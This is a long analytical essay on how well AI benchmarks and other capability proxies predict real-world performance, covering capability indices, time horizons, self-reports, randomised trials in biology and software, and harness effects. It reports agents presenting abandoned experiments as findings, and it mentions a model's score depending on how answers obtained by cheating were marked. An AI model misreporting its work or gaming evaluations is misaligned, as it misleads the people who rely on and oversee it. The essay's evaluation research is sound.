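We set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0. Under the formula, a model scores 27% when its capability is one unit below a benchmark's difficulty and 73% when it is one unit above. X is therefore at −1 and Y at 1. Y scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2, which puts Z at 3. X and Z are four units apart, although they were not tested on the same benchmark.

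The comparison depends entirely on Y. Suppose Y's developers had trained it on questions like those in the hard benchmark, and it scored 50% there instead of 27%. The fit would then put the hard benchmark at 1 and Z at 2, so Z's estimate would fall by one unit because of how Y was trained. In the real index, many models link each pair of benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues excluded models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Both limit how much any one model can distort the scale, but a peculiarity shared by most of the linking models would still distort it. For example, if reasoning models provide most of the links between old and new benchmarks, the scale depends on how hard those benchmarks are for reasoning models in particular.

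Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method simplifies by reducing every model to one number. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues also say their benchmarks are probably weighted towards maths and reasoning. The mix of benchmarks affects how new designs rank. For example, an index made mostly of reasoning benchmarks would rank the looped models described earlier higher than one made mostly of factual questions, because those models were better at reasoning than their loss suggested but worse at recalling facts than a full-sized model.

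### How a time horizon works

An index of 2.65, which is what Ho and colleagues estimate for GPT-5, doesn't describe anything a person could recognise. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, uses a more intuitive unit. Skilled people do a set of tasks against the clock, a model attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success against the logarithm of the human time. This can be written as

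$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where $t$ is the time a task takes people, $k$ sets the steepness of the curve, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t = h$ the formula gives 50%, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

If $h$ is 60 minutes and $k$ is 1, the model should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A second model with the same horizon but a flatter curve, with $k = 0.5$, would reach 80% only on tasks under four minutes, so anyone who needs reliable work needs to know the steepness as well as the horizon.

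The curve again resembles the one from item response theory, with $\ln h$ in place of ability and $\ln t$ in place of difficulty. But psychometricians estimate difficulty from the test-takers' own results, while METR bases it on how long people need, so adding new models doesn't change the scale. This requires assuming that tasks that take people longer are also harder for the model. Yet one four-hour task might require a long chain of deduction and another many short searches. If a new architecture improves only deduction, its horizon will depend on how many tasks of each kind the collection contains.

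Fitting the curve also requires failures, because once a model completes nearly every task in the collection, the results no longer show where its success rate would drop to half.

### When two proxies agree

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that the logarithm of the time horizon was highly correlated with the Epoch Capabilities Index until METR's measure saturated. In 2025, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to a random 60% of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the other 40%. The line explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon ($R^2 = 0.85$), and the horizon doubled with each 0.19-unit increase in capability.

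Single benchmarks were usually worse predictors. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, gave an $R^2$ of 0.75, and the median across 18 benchmarks was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, though only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. The line based on SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average for every model. These comparisons are rough because the samples were small. Even for the full index, there were only about two dozen models, so the check on the remaining 40% used around ten.

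An $R^2$ of 0.85 also allows fairly large errors. Suppose the natural logarithms of the horizons have a standard deviation of 2, which would put a typical model a factor of seven above or below the middle. The typical error would be

$$2 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.85} \approx 0.77$$

on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 2.2. A model with a predicted horizon of two hours could easily turn out to have one of 55 minutes or four and a half hours.

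Agreement between two proxies doesn't show that either one predicts the outcome an evaluator cares about. Suppose an evaluator wants to predict how many software faults a model will repair in her customers' code. An older model has an index of 2.0 and a horizon of about 16 minutes, and it fixes 40% of them. A new model has an index of 2.4 and a horizon of about 72 minutes, exactly as the fitted line between index and horizon predicts. It might still fix only 40% of the faults, because its new design helps with well-specified tasks that a program can mark but not with her customers' untidy code. If she predicted more repairs from the higher scores, her estimate would be too high even though index and horizon were perfectly correlated.

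Two measures can also correlate because both rise over time. Newer models usually score higher on nearly any test, so a set of models ranging from GPT-4 to GPT-5 will show strong correlations between tests that have little else in common. Comparing models released within the same few months would be a stricter check, because it removes much of the shared trend.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why benchmark scores generally correlate. There may be a common factor of ability, similar to IQ in people, or companies may ensure that every release improves in many fields, for instance by buying training data for each one separately. If a common factor produces the correlation, a high mathematics score is some evidence of ability in a field that nobody has tested. But if the correlation comes from companies' efforts in each field, that score is little evidence of ability in a field they have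 neglected.

The correlation suggests that the index reflected more than skill at exams, at least for the models available in 2025, because METR's tasks are closer to real work than exam questions are. They take people minutes or hours and require a model to complete a whole job. A new model that fell far from the line would also be a useful warning that one of the two measures had stopped working as before.

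### Rating what each task demands

An index measures a model's average ability, but an evaluator often wants to know whether the model can do a particular task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) addresses this by describing tasks in more detail. Its system, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), uses written rubrics to rate how much each test item requires of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on a scale from 0 (negligible demand) to 5+. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version covers 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

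Running a model on enough of these items gives a profile of its strengths. Suppose a model usually succeeds on items that demand level 4 reasoning but fails most items that demand chemistry knowledge above level 2. It will probably fail a new item that demands level 2 reasoning and level 4 chemistry knowledge, but its average score would not show this. ADeLe trains a program called an assessor to make such predictions from the demand levels.

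The rubrics also help to explain why people disagree about whether models can reason. Tests that supported opposite answers required very different levels of reasoning, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), which accompanied the work's publication in *Nature*. Models' profiles also differed with their size, family and method of reasoning. Two models with equal averages may have quite different profiles, which is a reason to distrust single-number comparisons across designs.

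The ADeLe paper reports high predictive power both for new items from familiar sources and for new tasks and benchmarks, which it calls out-of-distribution cases. Success on the latter shows that knowledge of a model's performance can transfer to other tasks. The evaluator, however, needs to transfer knowledge from ten models to an eleventh with a different structure, and an assessor that is excellent at transfer between tasks could be poor at transfer between models.

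The method partly avoids the second problem, because she can run the new model on the battery and build its profile from its own answers. This takes more work than looking up a published score, but the new model doesn't have to resemble the old ones, as long as the 18 scales cover whatever makes tasks hard for it. If a new architecture tends to fail when relevant facts are far apart in a text, and no scale captures that, items with identical ratings will get different results and the profile will average over them.

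### Practice for the test

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without changing its architecture by training it on similar tasks. This differs from leaking the answers, because the model may have practised only the format without seeing the benchmark's questions.

In a 2024 paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt showed that "training on the test task", or training on data related to a benchmark's tasks, confounds comparisons between models. Newer models seemed to do better than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. That advantage largely disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same task-related data before testing them, so much of the apparent progress had come from differences in how much the models had already trained on such data.

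In the score model used earlier, practice raises the intercept for one group, and equal practice gives every group a similar intercept. Suppose an old model scores 45 and a new one 60, and both score 63 after the same fine-tuning. The new model's 15-point lead then came almost entirely from prior practice. If they had scored 55 and 70 after fine-tuning, the 15-point lead would have remained.

Equal fine-tuning is one of the few remedies that change the models instead of adjusting their scores afterwards. But it requires fine-tuning access to every model in the comparison, which rules out many closed ones. It also assumes that the training works equally well on each design. The experiments with locked models showed that fine-tuning can fail or give erratic results, so a gap that remains afterwards might come from a model that responded badly to the training.

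Whether to correct a score for practice depends on how the score will be used. Someone who will give a model the same kind of task as the benchmark benefits from the practice, so the score should include its effect. An evaluator who uses the exam to predict repairs should correct for practice unless it also helps with repairs.

### The arrival of reasoning models

The first reasoning models, released in late 2024, were a larger break. Developers trained them to write long chains of thought, which changed both their weights and how they ran. To test how well a forecast made just before this would have done, Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their capability measure from the start of September 2024. Over the following year, the best models scored slightly above the forecast. Every model that set a new high after the cutoff was a reasoning model.

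The paper describes the error as slight, even though the date was chosen to make the forecast look as bad as possible. The cause is also less certain than it appears. A program used to find the point where progress sped up placed it in April 2024, several months before reasoning models became common. The rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. On artificial data with no acceleration, the same program detected an acceleration 38% of the time.

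This was an error in forecasting scores over time. The evaluator needs to know whether scores still predicted results on real tasks for reasoning models, and a trend line doesn't show this. Scores could rise faster than expected while their relation to those results stayed the same, or stay on trend while the relation changed.

The comparison between the index and the time horizon comes closer, but its random split would normally put reasoning models in both halves, so the line Ho and colleagues tested had probably already been fitted to some of them. A better test would fit the line only to non-reasoning models and then measure its error on the first reasoning models. If their horizons fell consistently above or below the line, the size of the gap would directly estimate how much a change of this kind can disturb a calibration.

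Training compute clearly did drift as a proxy. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms added about 0.3 units of capability a year at constant compute, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. By their own conversion to time horizons, 0.3 units multiplies the horizon by

$$e^{3.69 \times 0.3} \approx 3$$

A relation between compute and capability fitted one year would underestimate the next year's time horizons by a factor of about three (range 1.4 to 6.3). The analysis excludes distilled models because the compute in a student's final training run omits the compute used to train its teacher. This change of structure made compute unusable as a proxy for capability, even for people who knew the exact figure.

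### Asking the model

Asking a model what it can do would take much less work than testing it. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested self-reports on an unusually varied group of models from 17 developers, including dense transformers, mixture-of-experts models and transformer-Mamba hybrids. Each model answered 300 questionnaire items 30 times, on habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. The answers formed five factors, including verbosity and guardedness (caution).

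The self-reports were very consistent. 151 people rated samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests to test whether the self-reports were also accurate. Across the five traits, the average correlation between a model's self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For guardedness, the trait on which raters were most reliable, the correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reports placed it slightly below average in caution, but raters placed it far above.

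Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but with only 25 models the confidence interval included zero. Self-reported verbosity also had little relation to how many words a model wrote (0.12). The raters' inconsistency capped these correlations at between 0.55 and 0.78, but even the lowest cap is well above 0.09.

The study concerns traits, not abilities. A model might report more accurately on whether it can multiply than on how cautious it is, since training often rewards correct arithmetic and seldom rewards accurate self-description. The warning about consistency still applies to abilities, because a model can give the same false answer 30 times.

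Contreras also gives a small example of two proxies that agree with each other but not with what they stand for. On responsiveness, meaning how well a reply engages with the request, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. Anyone who checked the self-reports only against the model ratings would have thought they worked fairly well. The difference between the two correlations is only just significant ($p = 0.04$), and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

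### Borrowing a family's best score

Published scores usually belong to a particular configuration of a model, such as one with maximum reasoning effort, but an evaluator may not know which configuration she is dealing with. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied how well ten models cope with missing, irrelevant or incorrect information. Its records didn't identify the effort setting for every model, so it used each family's highest published score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks.

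The highest score in a family is at least as high as the score of the tested configuration, so substituting it overstates the score of any model that ran with less effort. The overstatement varies between families, which can reverse their order.

More capable models tended to lose less of their score when the information was faulty, but the relation was weak and, with only ten models, not statistically significant. The table shows four of them on APEX-Agents, a set of professional tasks in banking, consulting and law. The last column gives the share of the original score lost.

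| Model | Index used | Score with clean information | Score with faulty information | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% |

The two DeepSeek models differed by one point on the index but tenfold in loss. The borrowed scores can't explain this contrast, because both models ran at maximum reasoning effort, the same setting used for their index scores. However, each model attempted versions of only 25 tasks.

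The index was not much better at predicting scores with clean information. The published figures give a correlation of 0.21 across the ten models on APEX-Agents and 0.43 on Toolathlon, whose tasks involve using several software tools. Kimi-K3 accounts for much of the weak correlation on APEX-Agents, where it scored lowest despite having the third-highest index score. Without it, the correlation would be 0.64. On Toolathlon, it did as well as Claude Opus 5. All the models ran in the same harness, Codex CLI, with a 30-minute limit on each APEX-Agents task, so Kimi-K3's low score could reflect either less ability at this work than its index suggested or only a poor fit with those conditions.

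## Calibration against direct tests: trials of the real task

Benchmark scores can agree closely with one another and still predict performance on real work poorly. To check how well they predict it, someone has to set up the real task and have a model, or people using a model, attempt it. These trials are slow and expensive, so few have been done, and developers have often released better models by the time the results appear.

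### Beginners in a laboratory

Concern about AI and biological weapons comes partly from written tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and 172 of its 279 questions need images, so a text-only score uses only the other 107. On a similar test about human pathogens, a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert, even though the experts answered questions chosen to suit their own fields.

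In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that do well on such tests can help a beginner in the laboratory. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial ran from June to August 2025 with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was added partway through.

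The researchers chose these models for their results on the virology test and two other kinds of written benchmark. They also cite earlier work in which leading models outperformed experts on such tests. But participants could switch between models freely, so the trial can't show whether models with higher scores helped more. It compares two groups of people, which gives an evaluator only one data point on how benchmark scores relate to how much models help.

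The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

This doesn't show that the models were useless. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have been ahead, with 7.8%. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting success to a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

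The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that access to models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They designed this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than a planned one. Still, it makes a fivefold effect on a typical task unlikely, and is stronger evidence against one than the main outcome alone.

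Other results also point to a modest benefit. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.059$). The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored. Counting only completed tasks misses the benefit to a beginner who gets further before failing.

The benefit looks much larger when the work stays on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This ratio measures correct answers, whereas the other measures finished laboratory work. Still, the contrast suggests that some of the benefit is lost when novices have to carry out the work in a laboratory.

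Hong and colleagues offer several explanations. Benchmark questions come from experts who use technical terms, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong reply. Physical skills may also be easier to learn from a demonstration, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Four in ten people in the model group never showed a model an image of their work. However, people who used the models more did no better on the cell culture task, so encouraging more use might not have helped. For one of the other tasks, the models often gave wrong information, which manual skill would not correct.

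### Experienced developers

An evaluator who wants to predict software repairs has more direct evidence. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomised trial with 16 developers and 246 real tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

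Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. Before the trial, the developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%. Afterwards, the developers still believed it had saved them 20%. Users' opinions would have been a poor proxy for usefulness here, because the developers mistook a slowdown for a speedup.

Benchmarks would have misled people too. The best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test mentioned earlier. This is consistent with the trial because the benchmark measures how often a model's fix for a self-contained problem passes an automatic test. A developer who knows a million-line project may need less time to write a fix than to explain the problem, wait for the model and check its work.

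Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed. They stress that the result is specific to this setting and these tools. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, for example, and people working on an unfamiliar project might well have benefited.

METR (2026) then tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools. The second trial began in August 2025 and collected data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who were also in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

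METR considers these figures very weak evidence about the size of the change, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that mattered most. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that he expected to take two hours with AI and twenty without it. When developers leave out the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial underestimates its effect.

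METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate. Direct tests can also have validity problems, and in this design the problems grow as the tools improve. An evaluator who compared the 2025 and 2026 results to see how usefulness had changed would be comparing different selections of work as well as different generations of models.

### Passing the tests and passing review

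METR (2026) also examined the benchmark itself, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from open-source projects. A program marks each answer by running tests on the repaired code, whereas in real projects maintainers decide whether to accept a change. METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without telling them who or what had written each patch.

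Maintainers sometimes disagree even about good work. When METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this correction, acceptance was still about 24 percentage points lower than the score from automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

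The gap was not the same for every model. METR converted both kinds of result into time horizons.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
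| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For the evaluator with her curve and her eleventh model, this is the most useful table in the literature on direct tests. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 passed almost the same number of tests, but maintainers found GPT-5's code much lower in quality than the Anthropic models' code. The automatic tests overstate the horizon by a factor of two for the oldest model and nearly twenty for GPT-5, so she couldn't correct the benchmark by multiplying every score by the same constant.

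The individual horizons are rough, though, because most tasks on this benchmark are short and similar in length, so METR had to extrapolate. It treats only the general overstatement as well established. METR also found that acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant when it looked only at models that had been the best of their time.

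METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human developers normally get. Many rejections were about style or the project's conventions, and better instructions might have prevented some of them.

A benchmark can also be defective regardless of how closely it resembles real work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that wasn't in the problem description. Others checked for features not included in the description.

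That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If they were all impossible to solve from the description, no model could score above about 84% without prior exposure to the problems or their solutions, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three leading models to check for such exposure, and all three could reproduce specific details of a problem or its official solution for at least some tasks. Faulty tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, so the audit doesn't show whether to adjust a given score up or down.

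The audit seems to conflict with METR's finding of only 1 problem in 27 where maintainers would have accepted a patch that the tests rejected. But the samples differ, since OpenAI deliberately picked problems that its model often failed, while METR's small set was neither random nor chosen for difficulty. The questions also differ, because a test may be able to reject a correct patch even if the patches it actually rejected were bad.

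OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later found similar problems there. Its plausible explanation is that the tests come from real projects, where people wrote them to check one specific change, not to recognise every correct solution.

### Agents on open research questions

Research often lacks the tests that software repairs have, and agents have done best on research tasks with a fixed target, such as training a small model faster. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on open-ended research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage and separate funds for experiments. Members of the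 original teams then graded its paper.

Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6, but the agents had done all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators beforehand, nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The group's median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

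The agents struggled with judgement. One planned to spend about 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after five hours. Both tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them when the first results were poor, and presented the failure as a finding. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added qualifications and left the study design unchanged. Neither agent used even half of its model usage budget.

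This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. No human researchers were tested under the same conditions, and a good one might struggle to produce a NeurIPS paper in six days. NeurIPS reviewing is also erratic. When the conference repeated the process with a second committee, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected, so ordinary rejections would mean little. But the graders were confident and gave scores near the bottom of the scale, for reasons the agents had partly identified in their own reviews.

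Poor software around the model doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the harness OpenAI makes for its own models, and saw nearly all the same failures. The comparison with benchmarks is loose, because it sets a whole class of research tests against two projects. But it does show that a model can succeed at the engineering steps and still fail at the job those steps serve.

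### Hidden tests and simulated jobs

Some evaluators try to get closer to real use by holding back part of the test. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to build agents for industrial maintenance. Teams could see their scores on public scenarios, and the organisers then ran the entries on hidden scenarios involving unfamiliar kinds of equipment. The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 across 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 across 13 teams in the track for carrying out plans.

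*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to argue that leaderboards don't predict how agents will do in practice. The negative correlation is weak evidence, because its interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, which is also consistent with no relation or a moderate positive one. The paper calls the figure only suggestive.

The small number of scenarios may explain much of it. There were 11 public and 11 hidden ones. An entry that succeeds on 55% of scenarios in the long run has a standard deviation of

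$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{11}} \approx 0.15$$

or 15 percentage points from luck alone. The public leader fell from 8 successes to 5, while two other teams rose from 5 to 7. The organisers also selected each team's best public result, which tends to pick the luckiest attempt. With so few scenarios, a fairly stable order of ability could still produce a scrambled table.

The competition also can't show whether scores transfer between models, because every entry used Llama 3 70B and teams changed only the instructions or the software around it. The hidden scenarios are still simulations rather than real maintenance work.

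*Beyond Static Leaderboards* makes a more useful general proposal, which is to rank systems by how well their position on one set of tests predicts their position on another. It suggests three increasingly severe checks: new scenarios of the same kind, a type of equipment left out of the original ranking, and reworded or cluttered versions of old scenarios. All three change the task, so an evaluator assessing a new architecture would also want a check that leaves out a type of model.

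Other benchmarks copy paid work more closely. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* The review and the scores below are from February 2026.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Average human time | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 29 hours | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | 30% |
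| GDPval | Office tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |

Models did far better on GDPval, whose tasks take a person seven hours, than on APEX-Agents, whose tasks take two. The scores aren't directly comparable, since GDPval counts the share of outputs that experts judged at least as good as a person's and APEX-Agents uses a list of facts to check. Even so, the time a person needs is not the only thing that makes a task hard for a model.

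Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but they don't think a high score would mean a model could take over a job. In each benchmark, the model gets one fixed request and hands in one result. It doesn't have to find out what the client really wants, deal with a change of plan or know a company's habits. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply exactly the information the task requires, whereas APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files.

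The scores could also be too low. The first tests on the Remote Labor Index had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software installed. Later tests extended the time limit and added software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. APEX-Agents makes the model manage 79 tools, many of which only wrap programs it can probably use directly. None of these results show how well a benchmark score predicts success with real clients, so the benchmarks remain proxies, though better ones than exam questions.

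### Three causes of a gap

When a direct test gives a worse result than the proxy led people to expect, there are three possible causes.

- **An invalid proxy.** The model can't do the real task, even though earlier models with the same score could or people assumed that they would.
- **A human or organisational bottleneck.** The model provides useful work, but the people around it can't use it fully. A beginner may not recognise a good answer, or a company may have too few people to check the code.
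- **Weak elicitation.** The model could do the task, but the trial used poor prompts, the wrong tools or too little time.

When a model does worse in a trial of the real task than a proxy predicted, the reason matters for estimating its capability. If the proxy was invalid, the evaluator overestimated the model. If a bottleneck outside the model limited the result, her estimate of the model may be right even though her forecast of its effect was wrong. If elicitation was weak, the direct test underestimated the model. Bottlenecks and weak elicitation can also disappear without any change to the model, as users learn or somebody writes better software, so neither is a good reason to feel reassured about a dangerous ability.

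Suppose an evaluator expects from an exam that a company will accept 60 of a model's 100 repairs, but it accepts only 30. She lets the model read reviewers' comments and revise, and the number rises to 42. She then finds eight sound patches that nobody had time to review, which makes 50. Of the original gap of 30, she can attribute 12 to elicitation and 8 to a bottleneck in review. The other 10 are probably the exam's error, but this figure is the least certain because a still better harness might close more of the gap.

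The published trials seldom allow such a clean division. In the laboratory trial, the models gave wrong information, which suggests a limit of the written tests, but beginners also had trouble asking questions and judging the answers, which suggests a limit in the users. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than novices who had their help, which also suggests that users were getting less than the models could give. A novice's poor prompt is weak elicitation if the question is what the model can do, but a bottleneck if the question is what a novice can do with the model, because the novice is then part of the system.

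In METR's maintainer study, the proxy was incomplete because automatic tests don't check code quality, and elicitation may have been weak because the models couldn't revise their work. The research study is the most likely case of an invalid proxy, because the agents worked almost alone, which rules out most human bottlenecks, and the failures persisted with another model and harness. However, two harnesses are a small sample of those that could be built.

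Organisational bottlenecks are easiest to see in companies. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had grown several times faster than those gains. Longer reviews suggest that teams can't check the extra code quickly enough. The increase in bugs could come from hurried reviews or from worse code. We can't tell which from these figures, because they come from a vendor and teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI.

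### How to recalibrate after a structural change

None of these studies fitted a relation between a proxy and a real task, then refitted it after changing the models' internal structure. The maintainer study comes closest because it has both proxy and real-task results for five models. But those models differ in training and size as well as in any changes to their internal structure, and five are too few to separate these causes. The other trials either pool several models or test only one or two.

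A study that did recalibrate would give the exam and the real repairs to models of both designs. With $x$ for the exam score, measured from the average, $r$ for the share of repairs that maintainers accept, and $D$ equal to 0 for the old design and 1 for the new, it would fit

$$r = \alpha + \beta x + \delta D + \gamma xD + \varepsilon$$

$\delta$ is how much better or worse the new design does on real repairs than the old one at an average exam score, and $\gamma$ is how much the slope changes. If both are close to zero, the old curve still works. If $\delta = -0.10$, a model of the new design gets ten fewer repairs accepted per hundred than a model of the old design when both have an average exam score.

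The evaluator has only one new model, which is a serious limitation. Say that each model attempts 50 repairs and succeeds on about half. Chance then gives each result a standard error of about 7 points. Models of one design also scatter around the curve, by perhaps 8 points. Leaving aside the slope, the standard error of $\delta$ in percentage points with ten old models and $n$ new ones is about

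$$\sqrt{(7^2 + 8^2)\left(\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{n}\right)}$$

For $n = 1$ this is 11 points, so a single new model would have to miss the curve by about 22 points before she could confidently attribute the miss to anything other than ordinary variation. With three new models, the miss would have to be about 14 points. Testing the single new model on thousands more repairs would help little, because she still wouldn't know whether its position relative to the curve was typical of its design.

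A developer could get a clearer answer by training pairs of models on the same data with the same recipe, one with the structural change and one without. The controlled experiments on looping did this, but they measured performance on exam-like tasks. Here, both models in each pair would attempt real repairs. The researchers should write down the predictions from the old curve before they see the results, and the reviewers shouldn't know which design produced which patch.

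The study would also need to distinguish the three causes. Running each model once in a common harness and once in the best one its maker can supply would show how much of a shift depends on elicitation. A separate group of developers could then use the models on randomly assigned tasks. If the new design matched the old one when working alone but not when people used it, the exam would still be a good measure of the model, and the problem would be in how people and the model work together.

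Training matched pairs of large models is too expensive for outsiders, but they can study changes that don't require training. They can run an open-weight model with short and long reasoning, or at full precision and compressed, and give every version both the exam and the repairs. Comparing each model with itself removes most of the variation between models. Suppose long reasoning raised exam scores by five points and accepted repairs by twenty, while the old curve predicted that repairs would rise by only six. The evaluator would then know that her calibration underestimates the effect of that change on repairs by fourteen points.

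## Practice with deployed systems: harnesses, scoring rules and thresholds

Developers and regulators can seldom wait for a study of that kind. They have to decide about one system, often within weeks, using whatever scores exist. In 2026, scores for two OpenAI models varied widely even though the models themselves hadn't changed. One model's score depended on the harness, and the other's on how evaluators marked answers that the model got by cheating.

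### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score compares the number of actions they use with a human baseline. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports scores of 62.7% with a "Standard" harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness.

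The harnesses differ in what information they keep for the model. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the record grows too long, the adapter condenses it, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output.

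ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses. The table rounds the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

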